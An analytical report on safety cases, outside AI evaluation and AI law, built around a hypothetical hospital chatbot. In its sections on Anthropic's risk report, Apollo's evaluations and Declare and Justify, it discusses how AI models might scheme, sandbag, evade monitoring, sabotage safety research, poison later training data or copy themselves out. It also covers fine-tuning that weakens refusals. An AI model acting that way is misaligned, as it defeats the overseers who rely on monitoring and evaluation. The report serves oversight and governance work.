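With this list, the hospital could have discovered from its own records that at least one condition was false.

The analogy has limits. A chip maker can specify what its chip does and estimate how often the hardware will fail. No laboratory can list everything people will ask a language model to do, so its list of assumptions will have gaps. ISO 26262 also deals with hazards from malfunctions, but a model can give a patient dangerous advice without malfunctioning. Carmakers have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate. Carmakers also don't retrain the chips they buy, whereas customers can fine-tune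 a model, which can weaken its refusals.

The biggest difference is malice, because a carmaker wants the chip to work, while some people who download an open-weight model want to remove its safeguards. A safety case can reasonably assume that the hospital will keep the safeguards on, but not that an attacker will. For misuse, the laboratory has to show that the model is safe enough even if the user removes them. A laboratory that offers its model only through its own service can enforce some conditions itself by keeping the filter on and refusing to allow fine-tuning.

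### Why the weakest claim matters most

Suppose the hospital's top claim needs three sub-claims, and the hospital estimates how likely each is to be false.

| Sub-claim | Basis | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Alder-Clinic meets the emergency standard | Tested | 2% |
| The booking tool offers a same-day appointment when a patient needs one | Tested | 3% |
| Alder's original training data contained no patient records | Taken on the laboratory's word | 20% |

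The chance that at least one sub-claim is false can't exceed the sum of the doubts. This gives a guaranteed minimum for the chance that all three hold:

1 − (0.02 + 0.03 + 0.20) = 0.75

The 75% minimum holds however the sub-claims are related. If they are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.80, or about 76%. The maximum is 80%, because the inherited claim has an 80% chance of being true.

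| What the hospital achieves | Guaranteed minimum | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 75% | 76% |
| Halves both tested doubts | 77.5% | 78% |
| Eliminates both tested doubts | 80% | 80% |
| Halves the inherited doubt | 85% | 86% |

The easiest step for the hospital is to test the first two claims further, but even perfect tests would raise the minimum by only five points. Halving the doubt about the training data would raise it by ten.

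If the hospital wants a guaranteed 90% without further testing of the other two claims, the inherited doubt has to fall to 5%. The laboratory may never let the hospital inspect the data, but the hospital could add a filter that blocks anything resembling a patient record. The third sub-claim would then be that no patient sees a record from Alder's training data, which is true if the data was clean or the filter works. If the filter has a 25% chance of failing, independently of the state of the data, the doubt is 0.20 × 0.25 = 5%. The hospital can test the filter itself, so it no longer depends entirely on the laboratory's word.

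The 20% is a judgement, because the hospital has no way to measure how often a laboratory's statement about its data is wrong. If the real doubt could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, the minimum could be anywhere from 85% to 55%, and the case should give that range. The calculation also leaves out the chance that the three sub-claims aren't enough. None of them concerns advice about medicines, for example, so all three could hold while the assistant tells a patient to take a harmful dose.

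### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes the work behind Anthropic's pilot report, which took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and covered nine representative routes to catastrophe in 60 pages. Anthropic also set conditions for applying the argument to other models. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not, so a reader could tell that the conclusion didn't automatically cover every new Claude model.

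Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is three times as long. Its section on misalignment addresses the risk that a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in ways that make serious harm more likely later. The argument has eight numbered claims and covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" as of 15 July.

| Claim | What Anthropic argues |
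|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low |
| 3 | Unknown, severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment in particular contexts is low |
| 5 | Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from the misalignment in Claims 2 and 4 |
| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from the misalignment in Claim 3 |
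| 7 | The threat modelling is sufficient |
| 8 | Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low |

Because the claims are numbered, a critic can attack one without rejecting the whole report, and the wording shows where Anthropic is less sure. Claim 6 is only "somewhat likely" because Anthropic relies mainly on Claim 3 for that part of its argument. If widespread misalignment is very unlikely, less depends on the safeguards against it.

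Claim 1 supports much of the rest of the argument. A model with strong covert capabilities could deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Several later claims also rely on the absence of observed misalignment as evidence that little exists, and that inference works only if Anthropic would have noticed misalignment.

Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained misaligned models, the way it trained the covered models, and its alignment assessment. At least the argument from earlier models also depends on Claim 1. Multiple arguments give less assurance when they share an assumption. Suppose two arguments for the same conclusion each have a 20% chance of being unsound. Both fail 4% of the time if they are independent, but at least 10% of the time if both depend on an assumption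 that has a 10% chance of being false. The case should therefore show which arguments share an assumption, so that readers don't count the same evidence twice.

Claim 5 depends partly on monitoring. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably need to make several harmful attempts, and that the company would probably notice at least one and respond in time. Every step has to hold, so doubt about any of them weakens the conclusion.

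Anthropic lists four limitations after the claims:

- Models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.
- Capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow.
- Evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.
- Some misalignment in particular contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

The list is good to have, but its first limitation directly challenges Claim 1 and its last challenges Claim 4. Both would be more useful beside those claims, where readers could see how much of the argument each might undermine. Anthropic also had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 at AISI when it published the report. In GSN, that would be a reason to put a diamond under Claim 2.

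The exclusions matter just as much. The whole report covers three kinds of catastrophic risk: misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. It doesn't assess whether Claude gives patients wrong medical advice, so the hospital couldn't use it to choose an assistant. Anthropic's earlier *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, explicitly left out honest mistakes and intentional misuse. These are sensible limits for an argument about misalignment, but a reader who knows only that Anthropic rated the risk "low" may not guess them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the August report leaves cyber risks out of its core threat models. The objection carries some weight because Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" that month, according to Axios' *Anthropic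 sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Claim 7, that the eight pathways to catastrophe Anthropic describes are enough, is the hardest to support. The pathways include sabotage of safety research, poisoned training data for later models and a model copying itself out of the company. Anthropic's evidence is largely that it looked carefully and found no others. Nobody could offer much better evidence that there are no dangers left to think of. Anthropic at least made the assumption a numbered claim, so reviewers know to examine it.

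### Should evaluators check the claims that developers make?

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (30 September 2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify developers' safety claims. The proposal concerns loss of control through scheming, and Apollo calls its principles a minimal starting point. An evaluator with a specific claim to check knows which records to ask for, and readers can see which part of the developer's case failed.

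The obvious objection is that the developer then chooses which claims the evaluator tests. Alder's laboratory could claim only that the model refuses plain questions about pathogens. The evaluator would confirm this, and every published verdict would be favourable and correct, even though nobody had tested whether an expert could get past the refusals in a week.

Apollo partly answers this in a post from the following day. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) names four claims that every developer must be able to make confidently in order to continue safely:

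1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
2. Strong evaluations and attacks suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Someone would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

With a fixed list of claims, readers would notice if a developer left one out. But the developer could still weaken the wording, for example from "the model never attempted subversion" to "we are aware of no attempts". An evaluator should therefore publish the standard claim beside the developer's version.

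The third claim is also too strong for any realistic sample to verify, though one confirmed attempt would falsify it. Suppose an evaluator reads 10,000 randomly chosen transcripts of internal use and finds no attempts. The 95% upper bound on the rate is about 0.03%, so a million transcripts could still contain about 300 attempts. This bound assumes the evaluator would recognise every attempt, which is close to what the fourth claim asserts.

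Apollo's list also covers only subversion. GovAI recommends that embedded assessments cover at least how companies monitor their internal AI agents, what security controls and permissions those agents have, and whether the models are aligned. This minimum is broader but still concerns risks inside the laboratory. Neither list would have required Alder's laboratory to make a claim about pathogens or medical advice.

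The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, addresses the balance of power more directly. The signatories ask companies to host several evaluation organisations, give them full editorial control and protect them from retaliation for choosing reasonable methods. They also want evaluators to examine significant incidents of real-world harm, which are valuable because they raise questions that no developer chose.

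In its pilot at OpenAI, Apollo Research has turned the four claims into open questions, such as whether training incentivises subversion. That seems better than strict verification, because the team can report a problem even if it contradicts none of OpenAI's claims. It is also closer to Cotra's view that evaluators should investigate open questions. The objection defeats a scheme in which the developer alone writes the list, but it is much weaker if outsiders set a minimum list and evaluators keep some time for their own questions.

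### "Declare and Justify"

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that developers should publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and defend them. They wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and their argument has five steps:

1. Developers use evaluations to infer safety. If evaluators can't get a model to complete a proxy task, a stand-in for something dangerous, they conclude that it probably can't do the dangerous thing.
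2. This inference needs several assumptions to hold, and forecasts about future models need more.
3. Nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions, especially for harm that a model might cause on its own initiative.
4. Without that justification, the results support conclusions only about the specific tests.
5. Regulation that relies on evaluations should therefore require developers to list and justify their assumptions, with review by outside experts. Development should stop if the evaluations reveal unacceptable danger or the justifications are inadequate.

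Barnett and Thiergart identify ten assumptions and say that their list isn't exhaustive.

| Assumption | How well they think developers can justify it |
|---|---|
| **Existing models** | |
| Evaluators have considered every relevant way to cause harm | Possibly for misuse, much harder for autonomous models |
| A model that fails the proxy task can't do the dangerous task | Possibly for misuse, unclear for autonomous models |
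| Evaluators have drawn out the model's full abilities | Possibly for misuse, unclear for autonomous models |
| **Future models** | |
| Evaluators have considered the threats from the next models | Not yet for misuse, not feasible for autonomous models |
| The proxy tasks measure the precursor abilities, the early signs of danger | Same difficulties as for existing models |
| Dangerous abilities can't appear without those precursors | Not rigorously at present |
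| Evaluators have fully drawn out the precursors | Same difficulties as for existing models |
| Enough extra computing power separates precursor from danger to give a warning | Not robustly |
| Evaluators are tracking everything that makes models more capable | Perhaps, if developers report honestly |
| Forecasts from these results are accurate | Not without a track record |

Evaluators have to prove different things for misuse and for autonomous harm. For misuse, they need to find whatever human attackers would find. They can gain an advantage over attackers, for example by testing a version without safety training while the public gets only a monitored service. For autonomous harm, they have to get close to the true limit of the model's abilities, even if the model underperforms on purpose or finds a method no human would try.

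The first two steps are hard to dispute. AISI's cyber range, which no model could finish on a small token budget, shows how badly poor elicitation can mislead. The fourth step is also sound if the evaluation is the only evidence, but developers often have more. They can argue in a safety case that safeguards would contain a dangerous model, as Anthropic does in Claims 5 and 6. Bowman reports that current models can already do "a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring, so a case that depends only on inability may already be out of date. However, Jurkovic and colleagues accepted Anthropic's "low" rating mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and that judgment still depends on the assumptions about elicitation and proxy tasks.

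The fifth step is the most controversial. Someone can accept that a developer hasn't shown its model to be safe without accepting that development should stop. That conclusion also requires the premise that wrongly continuing would be much worse than wrongly stopping. The premise is plausible when the risk is an irreversible catastrophe, but much less so when the model resembles several others already in use. Barnett and Thiergart partly recognise this by applying their strictest standard, that the assumptions hold with "very high probability", to high-risk systems.

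Even there, a regulator would have trouble with the first assumption. No one can prove that a list of threats is complete, so a literal reading would stop every high-risk project, however careful its developer. A regulator could instead require several independent teams to document a search for threats, then judge the quality of that search. This would be workable, but the regulator would be accepting a well-supported assumption rather than a proven one. Developers would also have a reason to declare only the assumptions they could defend, so outside reviewers would need the power to add others.

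Developers have since done more to declare what they assume than to halt development. Anthropic declared its threat modelling as a claim and published its limitations, and outside reviewers found its evidence insufficient to confidently rule out misalignment. Under Barnett and Thiergart's rule, a regulator might have halted development based on that review. Axios reported in August that Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2 but was not slowing development broadly.

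The same reviewers also thought the risk was probably low, so the halt would probably have stopped work that was safe to continue. Barnett and Thiergart could reply that a best guess isn't good enough when the possible harm is catastrophic, and that if a halt is required only once reviewers are worried, the evidence may arrive too late. Their proposal allows for halting certain deployments as well as development, so a regulator could begin with less than a full stop. For example, it could bar a developer from giving a model powerful permissions inside the company until the developer had justified its claim that the model couldn't misuse them.

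## What does the law require, and what happens when a claim outruns its evidence?

A regulator would need legal authority to impose a condition like that. Most existing law on advanced AI deals with what companies disclose and claim, and very little of it specifies how to test a model. Courts have had little chance to decide what an evaluator owes to people who rely on a report.

### What the EU makes model providers pass on

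The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on passing information down a chain. It treats Alder's laboratory as the provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many kinds of task and be built into other companies' products. Under Article 53, such a provider must give documentation to any company that intends to build the model into an AI system. The documentation should explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for the company to meet its own duties under the Act. The provider can still protect its trade secrets.

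An annex lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture, licence, input and output formats, and some information about the training data. The list omits evaluation results, which appear in another annex on what providers of the most powerful models must document for regulators. The laboratory could therefore supply every item on the minimum list without mentioning the biology test. The general duty to explain limitations may require more, but the Act doesn't specify how much.

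Alder's laboratory might not owe the software company even that. The Act exempts a model if its weights and basic information about it are public, and if it has a free and open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. The exemption doesn't cover models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. If Alder qualifies, the software company has only what the laboratory put on the model card.

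### When a modifier becomes a provider

Fine-tuning can in principle make the software company a model provider too. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power that went into training the original. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* came out in July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply.

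Few companies will come close. The computation needed to train a model is roughly 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens. Suppose Alder has 30 billion weights and the laboratory trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The software company has 100 million tokens of clinic conversations and goes through them three times, which makes 300 million tokens. The model is the same size in both cases, so the ratio is

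300 million / 15 trillion = 0.002%

The company would have to process 5 trillion tokens to reach one-third of the computation the laboratory used. If it can't find out or estimate that amount, the guidelines set a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model. The company's fine-tuning takes about 5.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 1/600 of that threshold.

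The Commission set the threshold high so that most fine-tuning would not bring these obligations. A small company can apply a numerical test without a lawyer, and it would struggle to document a model it didn't train. But the test measures how much computation a company used, not how the training changed the model, and 6,000 coding examples were enough to make GPT-4o broadly misaligned. The guidelines don't bind courts, so a judge could decide that a small modification with large effects also brings these obligations.

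The one-third test doesn't apply to the original provider. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), any later development by that provider, including fine-tuning for a specialism, is part of the same model's lifecycle and doesn't create a new model. If the laboratory had trained Alder on the clinic conversations itself, the result would legally still be Alder, although its hash would differ and its refusals might too. A document can therefore name a model correctly under the Act without identifying the checkpoint that was tested.

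A modifier that does pass the threshold has duties only for its modification, as Orrick notes. For example, it would document the new training data but not the rest of Alder. That is reasonable for data records but a poor fit for safety, because fine-tuning can change behaviour that the new data doesn't cover.

The software company is also the provider of an AI system. If the system is high-risk, a category that includes tools for triaging emergency patients, the company must test and document the finished product. These rules would help the hospital most, but they don't apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the date of the amendments, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that they moved the high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028.

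The amendments also give the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising systems built on a general-purpose model if the same provider made both, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). Alder and Alder-Clinic come from different companies, so the AI Office would oversee the model and a national authority would normally oversee the product. A fault that arose from fine-tuning would concern both authorities.

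### What California and New York require about outside evaluators

Two American state laws deal directly with third-party evaluation. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after the governor signed amendments in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and both impose extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

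When one of these large developers releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* uses the same phrase.

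Neither law defines "extent", so a developer might comply by writing only that two outside groups tested the model for biological risks before release. Readers would not learn who paid the groups, what access they had, whether they could publish freely or what they concluded. METR's summaries routinely include most of that information, so the legal minimum may be well below existing good practice. New York's new oversight office can consider additional reporting requirements, and could use that power to ask for more detail.

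The California and New York legislatures both considered requiring audits. The California State Assembly analysed a version of SB 53 that would have required annual third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but the enacted law does not require them. New York's final RAISE Act also leaves out an audit requirement that was in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026).

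Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects to the omission. It quotes a report by California's own experts, who used the history of the tobacco industry to argue that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that companies' claims need independent verification. The objection has merit, but the value of an audit requirement depends on the quality of the audits available, and Brundage and colleagues thought that only their lowest level was achievable in January 2026. Starting the requirement in 2030 would have partly addressed that concern.

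Both laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon. If Alder were a frontier model, the laboratory's phrase "independently evaluated for safety" could fall under this rule, but the hospital's leaflet could not. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only use others' models, or build applications on them, aren't frontier developers under the New York law.

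A developer may redact the documents the law requires it to publish, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The rule doesn't seem to cover reports that evaluators publish separately, so evaluators still have to negotiate the right to describe what a company removed.

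Only the state attorney general can seek penalties for these violations. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California. In New York, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's RAISE Act expressly gives private citizens no right to sue under it.

Federal law could override both statutes, and SB 53 provides that it doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, has proposed a policy statement warning that companies may deceive consumers if they alter a model's outputs to satisfy state laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. The proposal concerns outputs, so it doesn't obviously affect disclosures about evaluators.

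### Workado and the wrong kind of text

The closest real case to Alder-Clinic involves a much simpler product, a tool meant to detect whether a person or an AI system had written a text. Workado, an Arizona company, sold the tool and advertised it as 98.3% accurate, mainly to marketers and other writers. It claimed to have trained the tool on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

According to the FTC's *Complaint* against Workado, students in Norway built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text, then released it publicly. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado did not build, train or fine-tune the model, and did not test it on marketing text. It took the 98.3% figure from the students' results on academic writing.

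The students also tested other kinds of writing and published the results. On non-academic text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written passages. Anyone at Workado who had read these results would have seen that the advertised figure didn't apply to most customers' text.

The FTC described the tool as barely better than a coin toss for checking AI-written marketing copy. That comparison is fair for AI-written text but too harsh for the tool as a whole. If the 74.5% overall accuracy and the 53.2% accuracy on AI text come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the tool correctly classified 2 × 74.5 − 53.2 = 95.8% of the human texts. It would have wrongly flagged about 4% of them as AI-written, whereas a coin toss would flag half. A single accuracy figure, even a correct one, doesn't show this difference between the two kinds of error.

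Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 21 August 2025 lasts 20 years and imposes no fine. It bars the company from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. Workado must also keep records of why its test data suits the product's expected uses. That duty addresses the central fault in the case, which was applying the students' test beyond the academic abstracts for which it was adequate.

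Two advocacy groups also asked the FTC to require independent testing. It declined, saying the ban on unsupported claims already offered substantial protection. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a requirement that Workado post a statement of its supporting evidence on the product's web pages within a day of making a claim. The final order still refers to a provision on public statements by title but does not contain one, so Workado has to keep its evidence for the FTC, but its customers may never see it.

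### IntelliVision and an undefined word

In the IntelliVision case, an outside evaluator had tested the right product, and the company's claims contradicted the results. IntelliVision advertised the facial recognition software it sold as having "zero gender or racial bias" after training on millions of faces. It also told trade customers that the software was among the most accurate on the market.

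IntelliVision had submitted its algorithms to NIST, which publishes comparative tests of facial recognition software. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, NIST's public results showed error rates that differed by sex and region of birth. In December 2023, IntelliVision was not in the top 100 on one common measure, how often the software fails to match two pictures of the same person. The millions of faces in its training data were images of about 100,000 people, plus variants the company had generated from those images.

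The FTC voted 5-0 to approve the final order, which prohibits IntelliVision from making claims about accuracy or lack of bias without competent and reliable testing.

The most useful document for AI evaluators is the two-page *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024). Ferguson declined to decide what "bias" means. One possible definition rests on equal error rates, and others might rest on a developer's intentions or care in training. But IntelliVision had not said which it meant, so Ferguson concluded that it had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation a consumer might give the word.

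"Safety" is at least as vague as "bias". By Ferguson's reasoning, the software company that advertises Alder-Clinic as "built on a model independently evaluated for safety" could need evidence that someone had tested the product's medical advice, because a customer could reasonably take the phrase that way. The company could avoid needing that evidence by naming the February test and saying what it covered. Ferguson wrote only for himself, but he relied on FTC policy statements from 1984 and became the agency's chairman in 2025. His reasoning may not apply to the hospital, because the FTC Act generally doesn't cover non-profit organisations, and many American hospitals are non-profits.

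Both orders appear to remain in force, although the FTC has withdrawn a related one. In December 2025 it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the first result of a White House plan under which the agency reviews all its orders for undue burdens on AI. The case pages for FTC's *Workado, LLC* and FTC's *In the Matter of Intellivision Technologies Corp* showed no such reversal in January 2026. The FTC's reasons for the Rytr decision also don't fit these two orders well. It objected to condemning a tool because somebody might misuse it, and said it would still pursue companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do.

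### HireVue's audit

An older example is HireVue's claim about an audit. In January 2021 the company, which sells software for assessing job applicants, announced the results of an audit by ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. HireVue quoted a finding that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". In the same announcement, it said it had stopped using facial analysis, which critics had attacked for years.

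ORCAA examined one use of the product, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. Alex Engler, then a researcher at the Brookings Institution, read the report and argued in *Fast Company* that HireVue had mischaracterised it. The audit did not examine the facial analysis at the centre of the controversy, but a reader who saw the two announcements together could easily think it had. HireVue also attached conditions to downloading the report, which made the quotation harder to check in context.

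HireVue received bad publicity, but no regulator is known to have penalised it for how it described the audit. The quoted sentence may have been accurate for the assessments ORCAA examined, so a case against the company would have depended on the overall impression it gave, much as a case over the hospital's leaflet would.

### A law that fixes the scope

New York City wrote the scope of audits for hiring tools into law. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer can't use certain automated tools to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

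The city's rules require the auditor to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For a tool that selects candidates, this is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, the ratio for women is

0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75

The law requires employers to publish this number but doesn't set a pass mark, so an employer may keep using the tool whatever the result, subject to other anti-discrimination laws. A fixed calculation is useful because any competent auditor with the same data should get the same answer. But a tool that picked candidates by coin toss would score close to 1 for every large group. The ratio also doesn't cover age or disability, or measure whether the chosen candidates can do the job.

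Even this narrow audit may be based on other employers' data if the employer has never used the tool. The result might be quite different for the employer's own applicants, just as Workado's figure was different for marketing text.

Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's consumer and worker protection department had enforced the law. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in about two years, which is poor evidence of compliance because the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools. Applicants may also not know that a tool screened them.

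An earlier academic study had found only 18 audit reports among 391 employers. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools influence decisions enough for the law to apply. Uncertainty about who needs an audit makes a precise definition of the audit less useful.

### Who can sue over a misleading report?

The FTC Act, like the RAISE Act, leaves enforcement to public authorities, so someone who loses money or is injured has to sue under other laws. An evaluator's client can sue for breach of contract. Victims of deliberate deception can sue for fraud, and some consumer-protection statutes also let buyers sue sellers. The difficult cases involve an honest but careless report and a reader who didn't hire the evaluator.

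Courts have long limited negligence claims when the only loss is money. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender relied on a borrower's accounts, which auditors had carelessly certified. New York's highest court refused to hold the auditors liable to the lender for negligence, because accountants might otherwise face claims "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class", but it left open a claim for fraud. Many American states now allow a claim by a limited group if the person who supplied the information intended to guide them in a particular kind of transaction, or knew that the client intended to. English law reached a fairly similar position in *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), where investors could not recover from a company's auditors for losses on its shares.

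The evaluator who tested Alder wrote the report to help the laboratory decide whether to release it. If the biology test was careless and the hospital sued the evaluator to recover its licence fees, the hospital would probably lose under these rules. Its case would be much stronger if the evaluator had sent the report to the purchasing committee, knowing the committee would use it to choose an assistant.

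Courts are more willing to protect people who suffer physical harm. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a Californian woman slipped in new shoes that carried Good Housekeeping magazine's seal of approval. An appeal court let her sue the magazine's publisher for negligent endorsement, although she had no contract with it. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland also faced claims over breast implants that the French company PIP had secretly filled with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system without inspecting the implants. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that a certifier of this kind has no general duty to test devices or make surprise visits, but must act on evidence that a device may not comply. A Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

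These cases suggest that a patient might have a better claim against the evaluator than the hospital would. But a patient of Alder-Clinic would have difficulty, because the evaluator's report was accurate about a February checkpoint and the misleading sentence was the hospital's. An evaluator isn't normally negligent because someone else exaggerates its work. That could change if the evaluator had approved the sentence or licensed a badge for the leaflet.

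A patient in the EU will soon have a more direct route to compensation. A new product liability directive covers software, including AI systems, that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and the manufacturer can't exclude this liability by contract. The software company would be an obvious defendant. The directive doesn't make evaluators as such liable, so claims against them would still depend on national law.

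### How much does a disclaimer protect its author?

A disclaimer can defeat a negligence claim, particularly between businesses. In the English case *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), a bank gave a favourable credit reference "without responsibility", and an advertising agency lost money by relying on it. The judges accepted that careless statements can create liability, but held that the disclaimer protected the bank.

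Disclaimers protect experts less against ordinary people who have little choice but to rely on them. In *Smith v Eric S. Bush* (1989), a surveyor inspected a modest house for a mortgage lender and missed a dangerous chimney. The buyer had received a copy of the report, which disclaimed responsibility to her. The House of Lords still held the surveyor liable because he knew she would probably rely on the report, she had in effect paid for it, and English legislation required such disclaimers to be reasonable. Patients are more like the house buyer than the advertising agency.

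Restricting a report to named readers is better protection, since it shows whom the author meant to guide. It works best if the report stays with those readers. An evaluator that publishes its findings and gives interviews about them will have trouble arguing that it never expected outsiders to rely on them, though it can still argue that the outsiders relied on them for the wrong purpose.

Neither device protects an evaluator that misdescribes its own work. TRUSTe, a company that awarded privacy seals to websites, promised to recheck its clients every year. The FTC alleged that it had skipped the check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. An AI evaluator would run a similar risk if it claimed to have tested the released checkpoint when it had only the laboratory's word that the checkpoint it tested was the one released.

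No court appears to have decided whether an AI evaluator owes a duty of care to companies that deploy a model, or to their users. The accounting cases may be a poor guide, because most AI evaluators publish for everyone and some work without payment. Courts also haven't settled how careful an evaluator must be. A judge can compare an accountant's work with detailed professional standards, but someone suing an evaluator would have to rely on recent documents such as AEF-1 or OpenAI's guidance, which were not written as legal tests. An evaluator would be easiest to sue if it had promised to follow one of these documents and then ignored it.

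## What should a scope statement contain?

Researchers and public institutes have proposed several reporting templates since 2019. Most of the basic requirements are the same, such as describing the model and the test, but the templates differ on what a writer must say about what nobody checked and what the writer accepted from someone else.

### What the templates require

The most widely adopted format is the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. It has a heading for out-of-scope uses, where Alder's laboratory could write "not for medical advice". The hospital would then know to avoid that use, but not whether anyone had tested the model for it. The format is still developing, and in 2026 NIST consulted on new templates for public documents about models and datasets, according to CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*.

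Later proposals deal more directly with evaluations. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) lists six things to report: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how, with what access, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed checklist for benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) introduces software that gathers published results and shows which details are missing.

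| Template | What the writer discloses about exclusions | What the writer discloses about inherited claims |
|---|---|---|
| Model cards | Uses the developer considers out of scope | Nothing specific |
| Audit cards, by Staufer and colleagues | Scope, limitations and limits on access | Assumptions behind the evaluation |
| STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | Which safeguards were active, and what result would rule a capability out | A third party's statement about any details withheld |
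| Evaluation Cards, by Ghosh and colleagues | Missing details, shown as gaps | Whether a result came from the developer or an outsider |
| Canada's advice for the AAIMES Network | Caveats, and contexts to which the result may not extend | The evaluator's relationship with the developer |
| Report contents proposed by Brundage and colleagues | Each exclusion and the reason for it | A level of assurance, which reflects how far the auditor trusted the company |

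The last of these is the most useful on exclusions because the reason for an exclusion affects what a reader should do about it. Brundage and colleagues give lack of resources, irrelevance and denial of access as examples of reasons. If the evaluator didn't attack Alder's safeguards because it had only two weeks, a customer could pay for more testing. If the laboratory refused permission, the customer might wonder why.

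STREAM requires writers to state which results, if any, would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and what would show their conclusions to be false. If evaluators can't name a result that would have caused concern, they have probably designed a test that could only reassure.

In its Evaluation Cards project, the EvalEval Coalition research group treats an absent field as "a claim not made" and never estimates a missing score, which keeps readers from filling gaps with guesses. The group also separates developers' results from outsiders' results for the same model and benchmark.

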